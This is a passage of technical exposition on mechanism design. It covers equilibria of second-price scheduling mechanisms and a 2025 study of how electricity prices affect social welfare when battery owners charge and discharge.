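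Under the second-price mechanism, any assignment can be an equilibrium. The chosen machine declares zero for its task and the others declare very long times. No machine can undercut zero, and the chosen machine is paid a lot. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the price of anarchy is infinite because the chosen machine may be extremely slow. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that no mechanism has a price of anarchy below n. They also designed mechanisms between these extremes by limiting the payment to a multiple of the lowest declaration.

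### Prices for household batteries

*Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies an electricity operator that influences battery owners only through prices. The operator announces a price for each of T periods, at which owners can buy and sell. Owners may store only surplus energy that could still reach a consumer. Social welfare is the total energy that reaches consumers, including energy from batteries.

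If prices rise over time, the price of stability over T periods is at least T/2, rounded down. Suppose there is one battery, which can hold one unit, odd periods have a surplus of one unit, and even periods have a demand for one unit. With four periods and prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4, charging and discharging twice would deliver two units and earn the owner 2. But the owner earns 3 by buying in the first period and selling in the last, which delivers only one unit. Any other rising prices have the same effect, because selling in period 2 and buying again in period 3 always loses money.

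Another option is to make the energy price negative when the network as a whole has a surplus and positive when it has a shortage. This can make the price of stability infinite, because the total doesn't show where the surplus is. A shortage in a part of the network that a battery can't reach may make the energy price positive just when the battery needs to store a local surplus. If the price has fallen to zero or below by the time nearby consumers need that energy, the battery's owner would lose money by storing it for them.

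Uniform prices give a price of stability of 1. Nobody can make or lose money by trading, so every permitted plan is an equilibrium, including the optimal plan and the one in which every owner leaves their battery empty. Krogmann and colleagues point out that such prices don't occur in practice and give owners no incentive to choose the optimal plan over any other.

With three or more periods, no choice of prices bounds the price of anarchy. Suppose a unit of energy can reach its only consumer by passing through T − 1 batteries in turn, each with a different owner. If nobody stores anything, no owner can deliver the energy alone, and neither can any group of T − 2 owners, because delivery needs all T − 1 batteries.
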